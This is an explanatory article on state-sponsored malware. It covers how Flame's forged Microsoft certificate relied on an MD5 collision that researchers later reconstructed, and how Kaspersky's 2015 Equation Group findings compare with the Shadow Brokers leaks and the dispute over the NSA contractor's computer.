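On 28 May 2012, Kaspersky, CrySyS Lab and Iran's computer emergency response team announced the discovery of Flame, the spying tool that shares some code with the earliest known version of Stuxnet. *Reconstructing the Cryptanalytic Attack behind the Flame Malware* (Fillinger, 2013) summarises those first reports. Flame recorded keystrokes, screen contents and sound from microphones, mostly on computers in the Middle East, especially Iran. With all its modules it took up more than 20 megabytes, which is very large for malware. It had been active since at least 2010 and possibly since 2007. In June 2012 *The Washington Post* reported, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had developed it together.

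Cryptographers took an interest in Flame because of how it spread inside a local network. An infected computer got others on the network to connect through it to Windows Update, Microsoft's service for security fixes, and then offered them a copy of Flame disguised as a fix. Windows installs an update only if it has a valid signature that traces back to Microsoft. Flame's makers produced one using a certificate they had forged, by a method nobody had published, through an attack on MD5, an old cryptographic function. The software that carried out this attack was not part of Flame, and outsiders have never seen it, but they worked out much of the method from the forged certificate alone.

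### What a collision lets a forger do

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, which for MD5 is 128 bits long. To sign a file, the signer computes its fingerprint and signs that. If two files have the same fingerprint, which cryptographers call a collision, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Collisions must exist because there are more possible files than fingerprints, so signatures are safe only as long as nobody can find a collision.

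Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found the first real MD5 collisions in 2004. Their pairs of files had to be identical except for a short stretch of random-looking data, so a forger could do little with them. In 2007 Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptanalyst, and two co-authors removed this restriction with the chosen-prefix collision. The attacker picks two different beginnings, P and P′, and computes two random-looking pieces of filler, S and S′, so that

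MD5(P‖S) = MD5(P′‖S′)

where ‖ means "followed by". MD5 works through a file from start to finish, so the attacker can then add the same ending to both files and their fingerprints will still match. In 2008 Stevens, the security researcher Alexander Sotirov and five others used this method to forge a certificate that would have let them vouch for any website. (A certificate is a signed file stating who owns a cryptographic key and what the key is for.) They released their software, HashClash, in June 2009.

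By then Microsoft had told certificate authorities to stop signing with MD5, but it had overlooked one of its own services. Companies whose staff logged in to Windows servers remotely could run a licensing server, which automatically requested a certificate from Microsoft. Microsoft still signed these certificates with MD5, and their holders could use them to sign software in Microsoft's name. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) states that an attacker needed no collision on Windows versions before Vista. Vista and later versions rejected the certificates for code signing, but only because Microsoft had included a field marked as critical, the "Hydra" extension, that the Windows checking software did not recognise. Flame's creators used the collision, the most sophisticated part of the malware, to remove that field.

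Fillinger describes in detail how the attackers prepared two certificates with the same fingerprint. One was an ordinary licensing certificate with an unusually long public key. The key contained filler, which attracted no attention because keys are supposed to look random. The other certificate, in the name "MS", had its filler in an obsolete field that Windows ignores. The attackers made that field long enough to include the Hydra extension, so Windows ignored that too. They requested the ordinary certificate, Microsoft signed it, and they copied the signature onto the other one.

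### A window of one millisecond

Before they could start computing a collision, the attackers had to predict the whole beginning of the ordinary certificate, including the dates and serial number that Microsoft would fill in. The serial number combined a running count of certificates with the number of milliseconds since the signing computer had last started. The attackers could raise the count by requesting extra certificates, but they could not control the clock, so their request had to arrive in the right millisecond. If it missed, the collision was useless and they had to compute another one for a new serial number.

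Sotirov pointed this out at a conference in June 2012. He and Stevens had faced a similar problem with their 2008 forgery. Their window was a full second, and they still needed several attempts on a cluster of 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. According to Computerwoche's *Flame crypto attack was very hard to pull off, security researcher says*, Sotirov thought the 2008 attack would have cost about $20,000 on Amazon's cloud and Flame's 10 to 100 times as much, or $200,000 to $2 million. *Flame's crypto attack may have needed $200,000 worth of compute power* (Goodin, 2012) reported the low end of that range.

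Stevens agreed with Sotirov about the timing but not the price. Sotirov had assumed that each attempt cost about as much as in 2008. Nobody yet knew how Flame's method worked, but Stevens expected it to be slower than the 2008 method.

### Finding a collision with one file

Microsoft's explanation refers readers to the published collision algorithm, and Stevens also assumed at first that the attackers had used his method. He would have needed both certificates to check this directly, but only the forged one was in circulation. The ordinary certificate that Microsoft signed is presumably lost.

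Stevens had written a program for this situation in 2008. He called the technique counter-cryptanalysis because it detects an attack from the anomalies the attack cannot avoid leaving. His 2013 paper, *Counter-cryptanalysis*, explains it in full.

MD5 cuts a file into blocks of 512 bits and keeps a running value of 128 bits. It mixes each block into the running value in 64 steps, and the running value after the last block is the fingerprint. In a chosen-prefix attack, the two files reach a point where their running values differ in a way that can be cancelled. A few specially built pairs of blocks, called near-collision blocks, then each remove part of the difference until the running values are equal.

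Two regularities in the published attacks make it possible to detect these blocks. Researchers know only a small number of differences between two blocks that are any use to an attacker. Also, somewhere in the middle of the 64 steps, the two calculations always become almost identical. Either they don't differ at all, or they differ only in the top bit of each of the four numbers that MD5 is working on. An analyst with one file can therefore proceed as follows:

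1. Run MD5 on a block of the known file and keep all the intermediate results.
2. Apply one of the known block differences, which gives a guess at the matching block in the missing file.
3. Apply one of the simple differences to the intermediate result in the middle, which gives a guess at what MD5 was doing there with the missing file.
4. From that point, calculate forwards to the end of the 64 steps and backwards to the beginning. This works because every step of MD5 is reversible.
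5. Compare the two running values after the block. If they are equal, this is the last block of a collision.

The backward calculation also yields the missing file's running value before that block. The analyst uses this value as the target for the preceding block, and repeats the process until no guess fits.

Stevens had a list of 222 combinations to try for MD5. A wrong guess produces an effectively random 128-bit number, so the chance that an ordinary block passes the test is about 222 in 2^128, which is negligible. The program ran on Flame's certificate for 0.03 seconds and found four near-collision blocks in a row. It could not recover anything that came before them in the missing certificate.

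The four blocks proved that the attackers had used a chosen-prefix collision, but from a different family than Stevens's. The differences between the blocks were the ones Wang's team had used in 2004, while Stevens's HashClash used others.

Parts of the work were also wasteful. Before searching for a block, an attacker needs a differential path, which is a plan for how the differences should travel through the 64 steps. The path sets conditions on individual bits, and more conditions leave less freedom in the search. Flame's first path had 328 conditions in its early steps. Stevens used HashClash to build a replacement with 266. When he aimed for speed instead, he got paths with about 276 conditions in an average of 15 seconds on a desktop processor.

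### Rebuilding the method

Max Fillinger worked on the problem in his master's thesis, which Stevens supervised. In 2015 he and Stevens published a fuller reconstruction, *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*. They knew of no earlier case of anyone reverse-engineering an unpublished cryptanalytic attack from real-world use.

Their central finding was that the four blocks work in pairs. MD5's running value is four 32-bit numbers, a, b, c and d. On their reading, the attackers started the blocks with fixed differences in a and d and variable ones in b and c. The first two blocks remove the difference in c, apart from a constant, and let b change more or less at random. The last two blocks remove the difference in b and the constant. This saves a great deal of computation, because the first two blocks do not have to produce an exact set of differences.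 Stevens had assumed in 2013 that they did, and had estimated that the second block alone took 2^44 runs of MD5's 64-step mixing routine. The reconstruction lowered that estimate to about 2^39.7, roughly a twentieth.

Before building the blocks, the attacker runs a birthday search, trying huge numbers of fillers until the two running values differ only in ways that the blocks can cancel. This search is shorter if the attacker is willing to build more difficult blocks, because more starting differences are then acceptable. Fillinger and Stevens worked out which settings were compatible with the four blocks they had, and ran simulations to estimate how long each stage would take. The unit in the table is one run of the mixing routine.

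| Attack | Runs needed | Compared with the 2009 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Published attack of 2009, limited to four blocks | 2^44.55 (26 trillion) | 1 |
| Flame, Stevens's preliminary minimum of 2013 | 2^44.3 (22 trillion) | 0.8 |
| Flame, minimum according to Fillinger and Stevens | 2^46.6 (107 trillion) | 4 |
| Flame, closest fit to the observed blocks | 2^49.3 (690 trillion) | 27 |
| Plain birthday search without any cryptanalysis | 2^64.85 (33 million trillion) | 1.3 million |

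So Stevens was right to expect a slower method. The closest fit would take about 40,000 hours on one processor core, or three days on 560 cores, which the two researchers call "large but not unreasonable even for academic research groups". But that is for one collision, and the attackers needed a new one every time they missed the millisecond. A hundred attempts would have taken ten months on those 560 cores. The failed attempts left no trace, so nobody knows how many there were or how much computation the forgery took in total.

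The figures also depend on the reconstruction. Fillinger and Stevens prove their minimum as a theorem, but it holds only if they have correctly identified the family of paths that the attackers used. They also treat the computation needed to plan the paths as negligible, which it is with a good method. If the attackers planned theirs as inefficiently as the results suggest, the attack took more computation than the figures show.

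However, more operations need not mean more time. In the closest-fitting reconstruction, the birthday search accounts for over 99 per cent of the work, and graphics processors are very good at birthday searches. The attackers may have accepted more operations because the work suited their hardware. Fillinger's other explanation, which could also be true, is that they never looked for the best settings because they only had to break MD5 in a reasonable time.

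Fillinger could not recover the attackers' algorithm, and much about their method remains unknown. In all four paths, every bit differs at one early step, which does not help the later search. Fillinger takes this as a sign that the attackers built each path in two halves and joined them by brute force. In his experiments, requiring this pattern meant trying about 2^13, or 8,000, times as many pairs of halves as Stevens's method needed.

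It is also unclear how the attackers used a shortcut called a tunnel. A tunnel is a set of bits that an attacker can flip without disturbing the steps already solved, so that one partial solution yields many. For the most useful tunnel, Flame's four blocks had 7, 13, 10 and 9 such bits. The maximum was 17 or 18, and chance alone would have given four or five, so the attackers had used the tunnel, but not fully. Stevens suggested that they took whatever bits were available. Fillinger calculated that this would produce only about seven on average, and proposed that they had done something to improve their odds. Four blocks from one certificate are too few to show which explanation is right.

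Outsiders were unusually lucky to be able to estimate the work at all. Flame's makers had to distribute the near-collision blocks with it because Windows could not verify the forged signature without them. Researchers could also use a decade of public research on MD5 to estimate the computation each stage required. Most parts of a state's tool have neither advantage, so the effort behind them is much harder to measure. Even for this attack, the estimate covers only machine time, and the blocks contain no evidence of how many mathematicians worked on the method or for how long.

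### Was it world-class cryptanalysis?

In June 2012 CWI, the Dutch research centre where Stevens worked, announced that the design of Flame's attack had "required world-class cryptanalysis". In the statement, Stevens reasoned that the attackers were world-class because they had used their own variant instead of the published software, and so had probably begun developing it before that software came out in June 2009.

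The dating is plausible. The forged certificate is valid from 19 February 2010, eight months after the release of HashClash, and there was little reason to start work on a slower method when a faster one was freely available. The attackers could have falsified the date, but they had no obvious reason to create a certificate that became valid only far in the future.

Other experts drew similar conclusions from the attack's novelty. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told Communications of the ACM that many organisations could have written the malware but very few could develop new collision attacks. He thought a state with considerable resources was very likely responsible. In eWeek's *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort*, Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky also took the new attack as a sign that smart cryptographers were involved.

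All these judgements came before anyone had reconstructed the attack. Three years later, Fillinger and Stevens still held that it had taken significant expertise, but they found "no indications at all of superior techniques" and several parts that fell short of the published state of the art. The attackers had developed a new variant, building on two public results, Wang's block differences and probably the 2007 idea of a chosen prefix. If they did this before mid-2009, very few people in the world had managed the same, and "world-class" is fair in that sense, but nothing in the certificate shows that they were ahead of the academics.

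The attackers might have had a better attack and kept it back, though Fillinger and Stevens see no reason why they would have. Counter-cryptanalysis was not publicly known, so the attackers had little cause to fear that one certificate would give away their method, and if they did fear it, they could have used HashClash and revealed nothing. This argument is reasonable for the people who made the forgery but weaker for a whole intelligence agency, whose best cryptanalysts may have had nothing to do with Flame. The reconstructed attack is therefore a lower bound on what the state could do, as with any recovered tool.

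An anonymous reviewer of their paper suggested an upper bound on the attackers' computing power. With enough of it, they could have found a collision by plain birthday search, so their development of a new attack suggests that they did not have enough. But a plain search takes about 48,000 times as much work as the closest-fitting reconstruction, or nearly two billion core-hours for each attempt. Even an extremely well-equipped organisation might prefer to avoid that, so the bound rules out very little.

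Woodward (2016) gives the most sceptical reading in *was flame really state sponsored*. He argues that many academic groups had the necessary computing power or could have rented it cheaply, that the knowledge was in the public domain, and that most experts outside government probably do not work for one. His claims about ability are well supported. According to the reconstruction, the attack could be run on a cluster that a university could afford, and CWI had said in 2012 that any knowledgeable attacker could take this route once HashClash was released. The best-known people able to develop such an attack were academics, which is also a problem for Green's argument.

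Woodward is therefore right that the collision alone does not identify a state. But there is no reason to think a university group computed it just because one could have, and other evidence pointed to a state. Malware analysts attributed Flame to a state before anyone had examined the cryptography, and officials later told *The Washington Post* which states were responsible.

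## What did Kaspersky learn about the Equation Group, and did leaks confirm it?

In February 2015 Kaspersky described a collection of malware, broader than Stuxnet or Flame, that it thought one team had been building and replacing since at least 2001. It called the team the Equation Group because it favored encryption, and rated it the most advanced attacker its analysts had seen. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) explains the tools at length but does not name the US National Security Agency (NSA) or any other employer. Dark Reading noted that Kaspersky does not confirm attributions of that sort.

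Others soon linked the group to the NSA. In *The Equation Group's Sophisticated Hacking and Exploitation Tools*, Schneier wrote that it was almost certainly the NSA and quoted a Reuters story in which a former NSA employee called Kaspersky's analysis correct. Much better evidence came from August 2016 onward, when unknown people calling themselves the Shadow Brokers published many of the group's tools. Anyone can now compare what outsiders worked out with what the NSA had built.

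### From one odd module to six families

The discovery began with a computer in the Middle East that Kaspersky's analysts nicknamed the Magnet of Threats because five known espionage groups had infected it. While studying one of those infections, a platform called Regin, the analysts found a module that belonged to none of the five. They searched for files that resembled it or contacted the same servers, and identified six main malware families. Kaspersky later said this investigation was under way by March 2014.

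An attack normally started with DoubleFantasy, a small implant that helped the operators decide whether a victim was worth spying on. It reached the machine through an infected web page, USB stick or disc, and sent back details such as the computer's network address, registered owner and installed software. The operators then either removed it or installed a full spying platform, which was EquationDrug or, on newer versions of Windows, GrayFish. The other three malware families were EquationLaser, an implant from the early 2000s that worked on Windows 95; TripleFantasy, apparently a later version of DoubleFantasy; and a worm called Fanny.

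EquationDrug is modular, and Kaspersky found 35 plug-ins and 18 drivers for it. Kaspersky believed the group had developed it from 2003 to 2013, before GrayFish replaced it. GrayFish is better hidden. It takes control before Windows starts, then decrypts itself in four or five stages, each unlocking the next, and deletes itself if anything goes wrong. It keeps its modules and stolen data encrypted in the registry, the database where Windows stores settings, so an antivirus scanner that searches files finds no malicious program. GrayFish computes the first key by running a hash function 1,000 times over an identifier unique to the victim's Windows folder, so an analyst needs the victim's machine as well as the malware file to decrypt it.

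The operators could be very selective about their targets. Kaspersky obtained a script that the operators had planted on hacked Islamist discussion forums. It ignored visitors who had not logged in or who used certain internet providers in Jordan, Turkey and Egypt, and sent each remaining visitor's username to a server that could attack selected users. In another case, scientists who had attended a conference in Houston received a CD of the proceedings by post, and the disc installed DoubleFantasy. Kaspersky concluded that somebody had intercepted the discs on the way, but did not know how.

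Kaspersky acknowledged that it might be seeing only a small part of the group's malware. The DoubleFantasy samples carried internal version numbers up to 13, but the analysts had found only four of the major versions.

### The module that rewrites hard drives

A hard drive contains its own small computer, with a processor, memory and built-in software called firmware that controls what the drive reads and writes. Manufacturers sometimes need to fix this firmware, so drives accept commands for replacing it. The file that impressed Kaspersky most, nls_933w.dll, uses such commands to install the attackers' firmware. Their code then survives even if the owner wipes the disk and reinstalls Windows. The file also gives other plug-ins access to sectors hidden from the operating system, where they can store data.

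Kaspersky recovered two versions of the module. The first, which dates from 2010 if its compile date is right, handles six classes of drive from Maxtor, Seagate, Western Digital and Samsung. The second, from 2013, handles 12 and adds makers such as Toshiba, Hitachi and Micron. The module selects a drive by its serial number and then sends a sequence of commands that depends on the manufacturer. For a Seagate drive, it orders the drive to finish any pending writes, load new firmware, identify itself and write to an internal log. Many of the manufacturers' commands are undocumented, so the developers had to learn them separately for each manufacturer.

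The replacement firmware is missing. The module expects another program to supply it, and trulycrisp's *Drive Firmware Security* points out that Kaspersky documented the two installers but not the implants they installed. Outsiders therefore know how the attackers got code onto a drive but not what the code did there.

Kaspersky identified only a few victims of the module and inferred that the group saved it for the most valuable targets. That may well be right, but Kaspersky's count includes only cases where somebody caught the installer. In a reply under Kaspersky's announcement, the researcher Costin Raiu explained that there is a standard interface for writing a drive's firmware but none for reading it back. A drive that the attackers infected and then left alone would be very hard to recognise.

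Antiy, a Chinese security firm, started checking Kaspersky's findings two days after they came out. Antiy's *A Trojan That Modifies Hard Drive Firmware* (2015) confirms that the module unpacks a driver, win32m.sys, which identifies the machine's type of disk controller and passes commands to it. Antiy traced one of the driver's functions to the command for identifying a drive, which also appears in Kaspersky's Seagate sequence, but had not decoded the others. Antiy admitted that it knew little about firmware and had got stuck. It had also started from files that Kaspersky had pointed out, so its work supports Kaspersky's reading of the module but does not reproduce the whole attack.

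Antiy learned more about the easier tools than Kaspersky had. It found that DoubleFantasy checks for 13 security products rather than ten, and added two version numbers and four command servers to Kaspersky's lists.

The two firms disagreed about what the module implies. *Russian researchers expose breakthrough U.S. spying program*, a news report from the time, quotes Raiu as seeing "zero chance" that anyone could do this with public information. This suggested that the NSA had the manufacturers' source code. Western Digital replied that it had not given its code to government agencies. Antiy thought that patient analysis would be enough, without documents from the manufacturers. Two projects from 2013, one by a team and one by an individual, had already taken control of drive firmware by reverse engineering alone, as EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group) pointed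 out.

So Raiu's claim was wrong as he put it. Supporting 12 classes of drive must take much more labour than supporting one, and the NSA may have had inside help, but the module doesn't prove that it did. A reader commenting on Kaspersky's announcement quoted a list of NSA intern projects, which *Der Spiegel* had published and the reader dated to 2006. One project was to modify a drive's firmware so that the drive concealed half its space. If the date is right, by 2006 the NSA considered at least part of this problem suitable for an intern.

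### Fanny, the victims and the dates

Fanny spread on USB sticks and mapped networks with no internet connection. It created a hidden area on each stick it infected. On an isolated computer, it copied basic information about the system into that area, then sent it to its operators when somebody plugged the stick into an infected computer that was online. The operators could send commands back the same way. Kaspersky's products had blocked the worm in December 2008, about six years before the company explained what it was.

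Fanny's two zero-days were both later used in Stuxnet. One was the Windows shortcut flaw, and the other gave the worm full control of a machine. Fanny dates from July 2008 and the Stuxnet versions with these exploits from 2009 and 2010, so the Equation Group had them first. Kaspersky concluded that the Equation Group and Stuxnet's developers were either the same or working closely together. The shortcut exploit alone would be weak evidence, because an ordinary trojan had also used it in 2008, but coincidence is less likely when two worms share both secret exploits. Kaspersky also noticed that Equation malware seemed to have infected some of Stuxnet's earliest victims, and suggested that this malware might have delivered Stuxnet.

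Kaspersky counted victims by adding detections on its customers' machines to connections to its sinkholes, the couple of dozen command-server domains it controlled out of the group's roughly 300. It found more than 500 victims in over 30 countries, though the Council on Foreign Relations' *Equation Group* puts the number of countries at 42 or more. Because the implants can delete themselves, Kaspersky assumed the true total over the years was probably in the tens of thousands.

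It had one other way of estimating. Three text strings left in the malware contain a date and what looks like a serial number:

| Date in the string | Number | Increase | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2008 | 82051410 | | |
| 3 September 2008 | 82053737 | 2,327 | 35 |
| 16 October 2008 | 82055898 | 2,161 | 43 |

If the number went up by one with each infection, the group was infecting about 1,750 machines a month, which Kaspersky rounded to 2,000. But nobody outside knows what the number counts. At that rate the group would have passed 100,000 infections in about five years, which doesn't fit well with "tens of thousands" over 14 years unless the autumn of 2008 was exceptionally busy. (The times in the strings are four hours behind universal time, as clocks on the US east coast are in summer.)

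It is also uncertain when the group started. The earliest samples have compile dates in 2002, and the group registered a command server in August 2001. Kaspersky thought activity might go back to 1996, because some of the group's domains were that old. But an attacker can buy an old domain, so the evidence for 1996 is much weaker than the evidence for 2001.

### A catalogue that was already public

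*Der Spiegel* published an NSA catalogue of spying devices and implants in December 2013, over a year before Kaspersky's report. Its 49 pages date from 2008 and 2009 and mostly cover the products of a division called ANT. One product, IRATEMONK, hides in a hard drive's firmware and takes over when the computer starts.

Schneier's *IRATEMONK* reproduces the page, which lists Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor and Samsung drives, the same four makes that Kaspersky found in the older version of the module. Operators were meant to install IRATEMONK with a tool called UNITEDRAKE or STRAITBAZZARE. Kaspersky had found its module among the plug-ins of EquationDrug, where it had also seen the unexplained letters "UR". *The Equation Group Equals NSA / IRATEMONK*, a post by Sean on the blog of the Finnish firm F-Secure, soon connected Kaspersky's findings to the page.

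This is a strong match but not a blind test, because Kaspersky's analysts could have read the catalogue. Their report mentions that another name they had found, GROK, appears in documents from *Der Spiegel*. But the drive makes are in the code, where Antiy or anybody else could check them, so the analysts could not have got them from the catalogue. If the catalogue's date is right, the NSA was offering the technique by about 2008, two years before the earliest version that Kaspersky recovered.

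### One number in 347 places

On 13 August 2016 the Shadow Brokers released an archive of nearly 300 megabytes, mostly tools for breaking into firewalls, and offered a second for a million bitcoins. They said the files came from the Equation Group but gave no proof. Nobody has established how the Shadow Brokers got them. CCDCOE's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* mentions as possibilities a break-in at an NSA staging server or an employee leaving the tools on a remote computer.

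Kaspersky tested the claim by looking at encryption. The Equation malware it had studied used two ciphers, RC5 and RC6, which normally prepare their keys by repeatedly adding a fixed number, 9E3779B9 in hexadecimal. The Equation samples subtracted 61C88647 instead. This gives the same result because the two numbers add up to 2^32 and the processor discards anything above 32 bits. Kaspersky's *Rare implementation of RC5/RC6 in 'ShadowBrokers' dump connects them to Equation malware* reports 347 instances of the subtracting version in the leaked archive. Kaspersky had seen this RC6 code only in Equation malware, and concluded with high confidence that the two sets of tools were related.

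Kaspersky's conclusion was right, but its argument was flawed. It had judged the number rare by searching the web, where 61C88647 returned two pages of results and 9E3779B9 about 2,500 hits. Those hits are largely source code, whereas Kaspersky had found the number in compiled programs. A reader commenting on the post pointed out that GCC, a very common compiler, automatically turns this sort of addition into a subtraction. Any program with the standard cipher could therefore contain 61C88647 once compiled. Kaspersky had also found the same constants in Regin, which it attributed to someone else.

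Better proof came within a week, when *The Intercept* published a previously unreleased NSA manual from the documents of Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor. The manual contains instructions to use a particular 16-character string with one tool, and that string appears in the tool's leaked code. Nobody has suggested that a compiler could have produced it. Schneier (2016), in *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak*, took the match as proof that the leak was real and that the Equation Group was the NSA. IBTimes UK's *New Snowden documents confirm leaked cyberweapons do belong to the NSA* reached the same conclusion.

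### What CIA staff thought had gone wrong

CIA hackers read the 2015 report with some concern. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing internal CIA files under the name Vault 7, and Dan Goodin reported in Ars Technica that they included a staff discussion of what Equation had done wrong and how the CIA could avoid the same mistakes. A US court later convicted a former CIA employee of leaking the files, so there is little doubt that they are genuine.

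One participant said the odd constant came from an encryption library that stored the number in its negative form. By this account, NSA developers had made mistakes with encryption, so the agency's cryptographers had approved that one library and told everyone to use it. If so, Kaspersky was right that a shared library tied the tools together, even though the number itself was less distinctive than it thought. Both explanations can be true, since a compiler could produce the same instruction from either version.

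The participants thought shared code had helped Kaspersky most. The NSA had standardised its encryption to make each tool safer, which also made the whole collection easier to recognise. The participants also criticised the reuse of exploits and the names that developers had left in finished files. Kaspersky had found over a dozen of these names, including STEALTHFIGHTER, DRINKPARSLEY and the username RMGREE5.

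Another comment relevant to Kaspersky's main conclusion described "Equation Group" as a label for a set of tools, mostly from the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, but some from the CIA's cyber centre. Kaspersky had grouped files by shared code and servers, which shows that their makers cooperated but can't show which agency each worked for. The commenter may not have known every tool's origin either, but was better placed to know than anyone at Kaspersky.

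### The report against the leaked tools

The most useful release for checking Kaspersky's report came on 14 April 2017. It contained DanderSpritz, the software NSA operators use to control a computer after breaking in. One component, DoubleFeature, lists the NSA tools on a victim's machine, so it must be able to recognise them. Check Point Research's *A Deep Dive into DoubleFeature, Equation Group's Post-Exploitation Dashboard* (2021) used DoubleFeature to match the NSA's names for its tools to Kaspersky's.

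EquationDrug is UNITEDRAKE, as the letters "UR" had suggested. Schneier (2017) pointed out those letters in *ShadowBrokers Releases NSA UNITEDRAKE Manual* when the tool's manual leaked that September, and SecurityWeek also identified EquationDrug as UNITEDRAKE. GrayFish is KillSuit. Check Point matched seven of KillSuit's numbered components to Kaspersky's diagram of GrayFish, including a flawed driver from a CD-copying program that both use to get past Windows security. Fanny is DementiaWheel, and MistyVeal, which checks that a machine belongs to a real victim and not a researcher, was part of DoubleFantasy.

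But Kaspersky misunderstood how the group's two main platforms were related, thinking that GrayFish had replaced EquationDrug. According to Check Point, each copy of KillSuit exists to hide and run one other tool, which can be UNITEDRAKE. The newer platform, GrayFish, could therefore carry the older EquationDrug inside it. Antiy had found a sign of this in 2015, when its GrayFish sample unpacked msndsrv.sys, a driver that also belongs to EquationDrug, but it noted only that the two were closely related.

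| Claim in 2015 | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A validator comes first, then a full platform | MistyVeal does this job in the leaked tools | Confirmed |
| EquationDrug, GrayFish and Fanny belong together | DoubleFeature recognises all three | Confirmed |
| GrayFish replaced EquationDrug | KillSuit can run UNITEDRAKE | Missed how they fit together |
| A module rewrites hard-drive firmware | IRATEMONK has the same four makes of drive and the same installer | Confirmed, though the implant is still unknown |
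| Nobody could do this with public information | Two public projects in 2013 managed it | Wrong |
| One group made everything | A CIA comment assigns some tools to the CIA | Probably too simple |
| Versions exist for Macs and iPhones | The leaks and the catalogue describe tools for Linux and phones | Confirmed for iPhones, unknown for Macs |
| Regin comes from a different group | Check Point mentions a link through MistyVeal | Still unknown |
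| Equation malware may have delivered Stuxnet | None in the leaked tools | Still unknown |
| Tens of thousands of victims, active since 2001 or 1996 | None in the leaked tools | Still unknown |

Kaspersky did best on questions it could answer from the files. It correctly identified what the main tools did and grouped them correctly. The leaks do little to confirm or refute its claims about victims and dates, because they consist mainly of software rather than records of its use.

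The leaks also contain much that outsiders had not described. DoubleFeature has identifiers for 17 kinds of tool that KillSuit could run. Check Point matched only three of them (UNITEDRAKE, the GROK keylogger and Fanny) to tools in Kaspersky's report. The others include SoberKnave, which uses the Wi-Fi card to get data out of a computer with no network connection, even if the owner has switched the card off. MagicBean intercepts Wi-Fi traffic. Check Point could give only the names of several others. Kaspersky had warned that it was probably seeing a small part of the group's activity, and this list gives some idea of how much it had not seen.

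Everything Kaspersky collected in 2015 ran on Windows, while the first Shadow Brokers archive contained tools for attacking firewalls. Antiy's *From Equation to Equation Group* describes how those tools let the NSA hide inside products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. Schneier's *Entries Tagged "exploits"* had already reprinted a page of the catalogue naming one of them, an implant called BANANAGLEE. But the exploits were new to the public, and when Cisco checked its products, it found a flaw it had not known about. The newest files date from October 2013, so the NSA had probably kept the flaw to itself for nearly three years. The April 2017 release included EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows file sharing that criminals and other states soon used in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks.

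The operator's side of the work was just as new, including the menus for choosing what to do next and the checks for whether colleagues had already been on a machine. One of those checks looked for other countries' malware, and fast16 was among the names in it.

Outsiders were slow to understand the leaked files. The framework had four exploits for gaining full control of a Windows machine. One of them, EpMo, had been available to anyone for nearly four years before Check Point Research's *The Story of Jian* (2021) made what the company believes is the first public mention of it. The same study concludes that a Chinese group, APT31, had obtained the files for another of the four and was using its own copy by 2014. A different Chinese group, APT3, apparently rebuilt an NSA exploit from recorded network traffic, according to Check Point Research. Foreign intelligence services knew parts of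 this toolset before any security firm had written about them. The Equation Group also reused another group's work, since one exploit in Kaspersky's report first belonged to the hackers who broke into Google in 2009.

Not all the code was impressive. Boing Boing's *The Equation Group's sourcecode is totally fugly* (2016) reported that Stephen Checkoway, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, had examined how BANANAGLEE creates its encryption keys and found the work poor. Kaspersky had inferred from GrayFish that its developers were top-calibre. Both judgements may be fair, because a collection this large has many authors.

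### The computer near Baltimore

Kaspersky's standing as an outsider came into question in October 2017, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Russian hackers had stolen NSA files from a contractor's home computer after Kaspersky's antivirus software detected the files there. The US government had already barred its agencies from using the company's products in September. Kaspersky responded later in October with *Preliminary results of the internal investigation into alleged incident* (2017) and published a full response in November.

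Kaspersky's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* gives the company's version. While investigating Equation in 2014, its analysts sent test signatures for the malware to customers' machines. These alerted the analysts but not the customer. Many of the signatures were faulty, and one went off nearly 1.5 million times in a month. On 11 September, a group of them began to go off on a single computer with an internet address from the Baltimore area, near the NSA's headquarters. Over about two months, the software detected 37 different Equation files on that computer.

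Some of the files were in a compressed archive, and the software automatically sent the whole archive to Kaspersky. An analyst opened it and found malware, what looked like its source code, and four Word documents with classification markings. He told the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered the archive deleted. The company says it kept only the malicious programs and found no sign that the rest had left its network.

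It also argues that others could have stolen the files from the same computer. On 4 October the owner ran a pirated copy of Microsoft Office, and must have switched off the antivirus to do so. The copy contained a backdoor, and anyone who controlled it might have taken the files. The antivirus also raised alerts for 121 other pieces of malware and unwanted programs on that computer.

Officials speaking anonymously said that Kaspersky's software led Russian intelligence to the machine. They dated the theft to 2015, but Kaspersky found only the 2014 incident. They also claimed, in a news report reposted on MalwareTips, that tests had shown the software searching for sensitive keywords as well as malware. *The New York Times* reported that Israeli spies inside Kaspersky's network had watched Russian hackers use the software to look for American secrets. Kaspersky denied that it had ever searched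 for words such as "top secret" and said it had found no intruders except the Israelis (Fortune, 2017). It did find one signature from 2015 containing the word "secret". It says an analyst wrote the signature to catch known spyware that looks for files with that word in their names, and that somebody watching his screen might have misunderstood.

In both accounts, an NSA worker had classified files on a home computer, and Kaspersky's software found them. In December 2017 Nghia Hoang Pho, a developer in the NSA's hacking unit who lived in Maryland, pleaded guilty to keeping such files at home, and *The New York Times* identified the computer as his. The accounts differ on what happened next, and the public cannot settle the dispute because officials have not published the tests and Kaspersky deleted the archive. Paganini's *Kaspersky provided further details on NSA Incident* (2017) presents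 both accounts without resolving them. emptywheel's *Kaspersky's Carrot and Stick TAO Compromise Incident Report* (2017) quotes an article noting that the company would not say when it adopted its rule about deleting classified material and did not provide a written copy.

Even by Kaspersky's own account, one of its analysts saw NSA source code and marked documents about five months before the company published its report. The report attributes the discovery to the Magnet of Threats and does not mention the computer near Baltimore. It is hard to tell how much that computer contributed. Kaspersky's signatures could match files there only because the company already had similar ones, so it had not learned of the Equation Group from this machine. But it kept the malicious programs it collected there and hasn't said which, if any, it had found nowhere else. No one can know, either, whether seeing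 the source code helped the analysts understand the malware they were studying.

The technical findings don't depend on how Kaspersky got its samples. Kaspersky published the samples' fingerprints, Antiy studied the same files without help from the NSA's documents, and the leaks later confirmed most of what the two firms had described. But Kaspersky may owe part of its best-known report to an NSA developer who took his work home to a computer running Kaspersky's antivirus software, which weakens the idea that the company relied only on malware from victims.

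## Why was fast16 explained only in 2026, and what did AI add?

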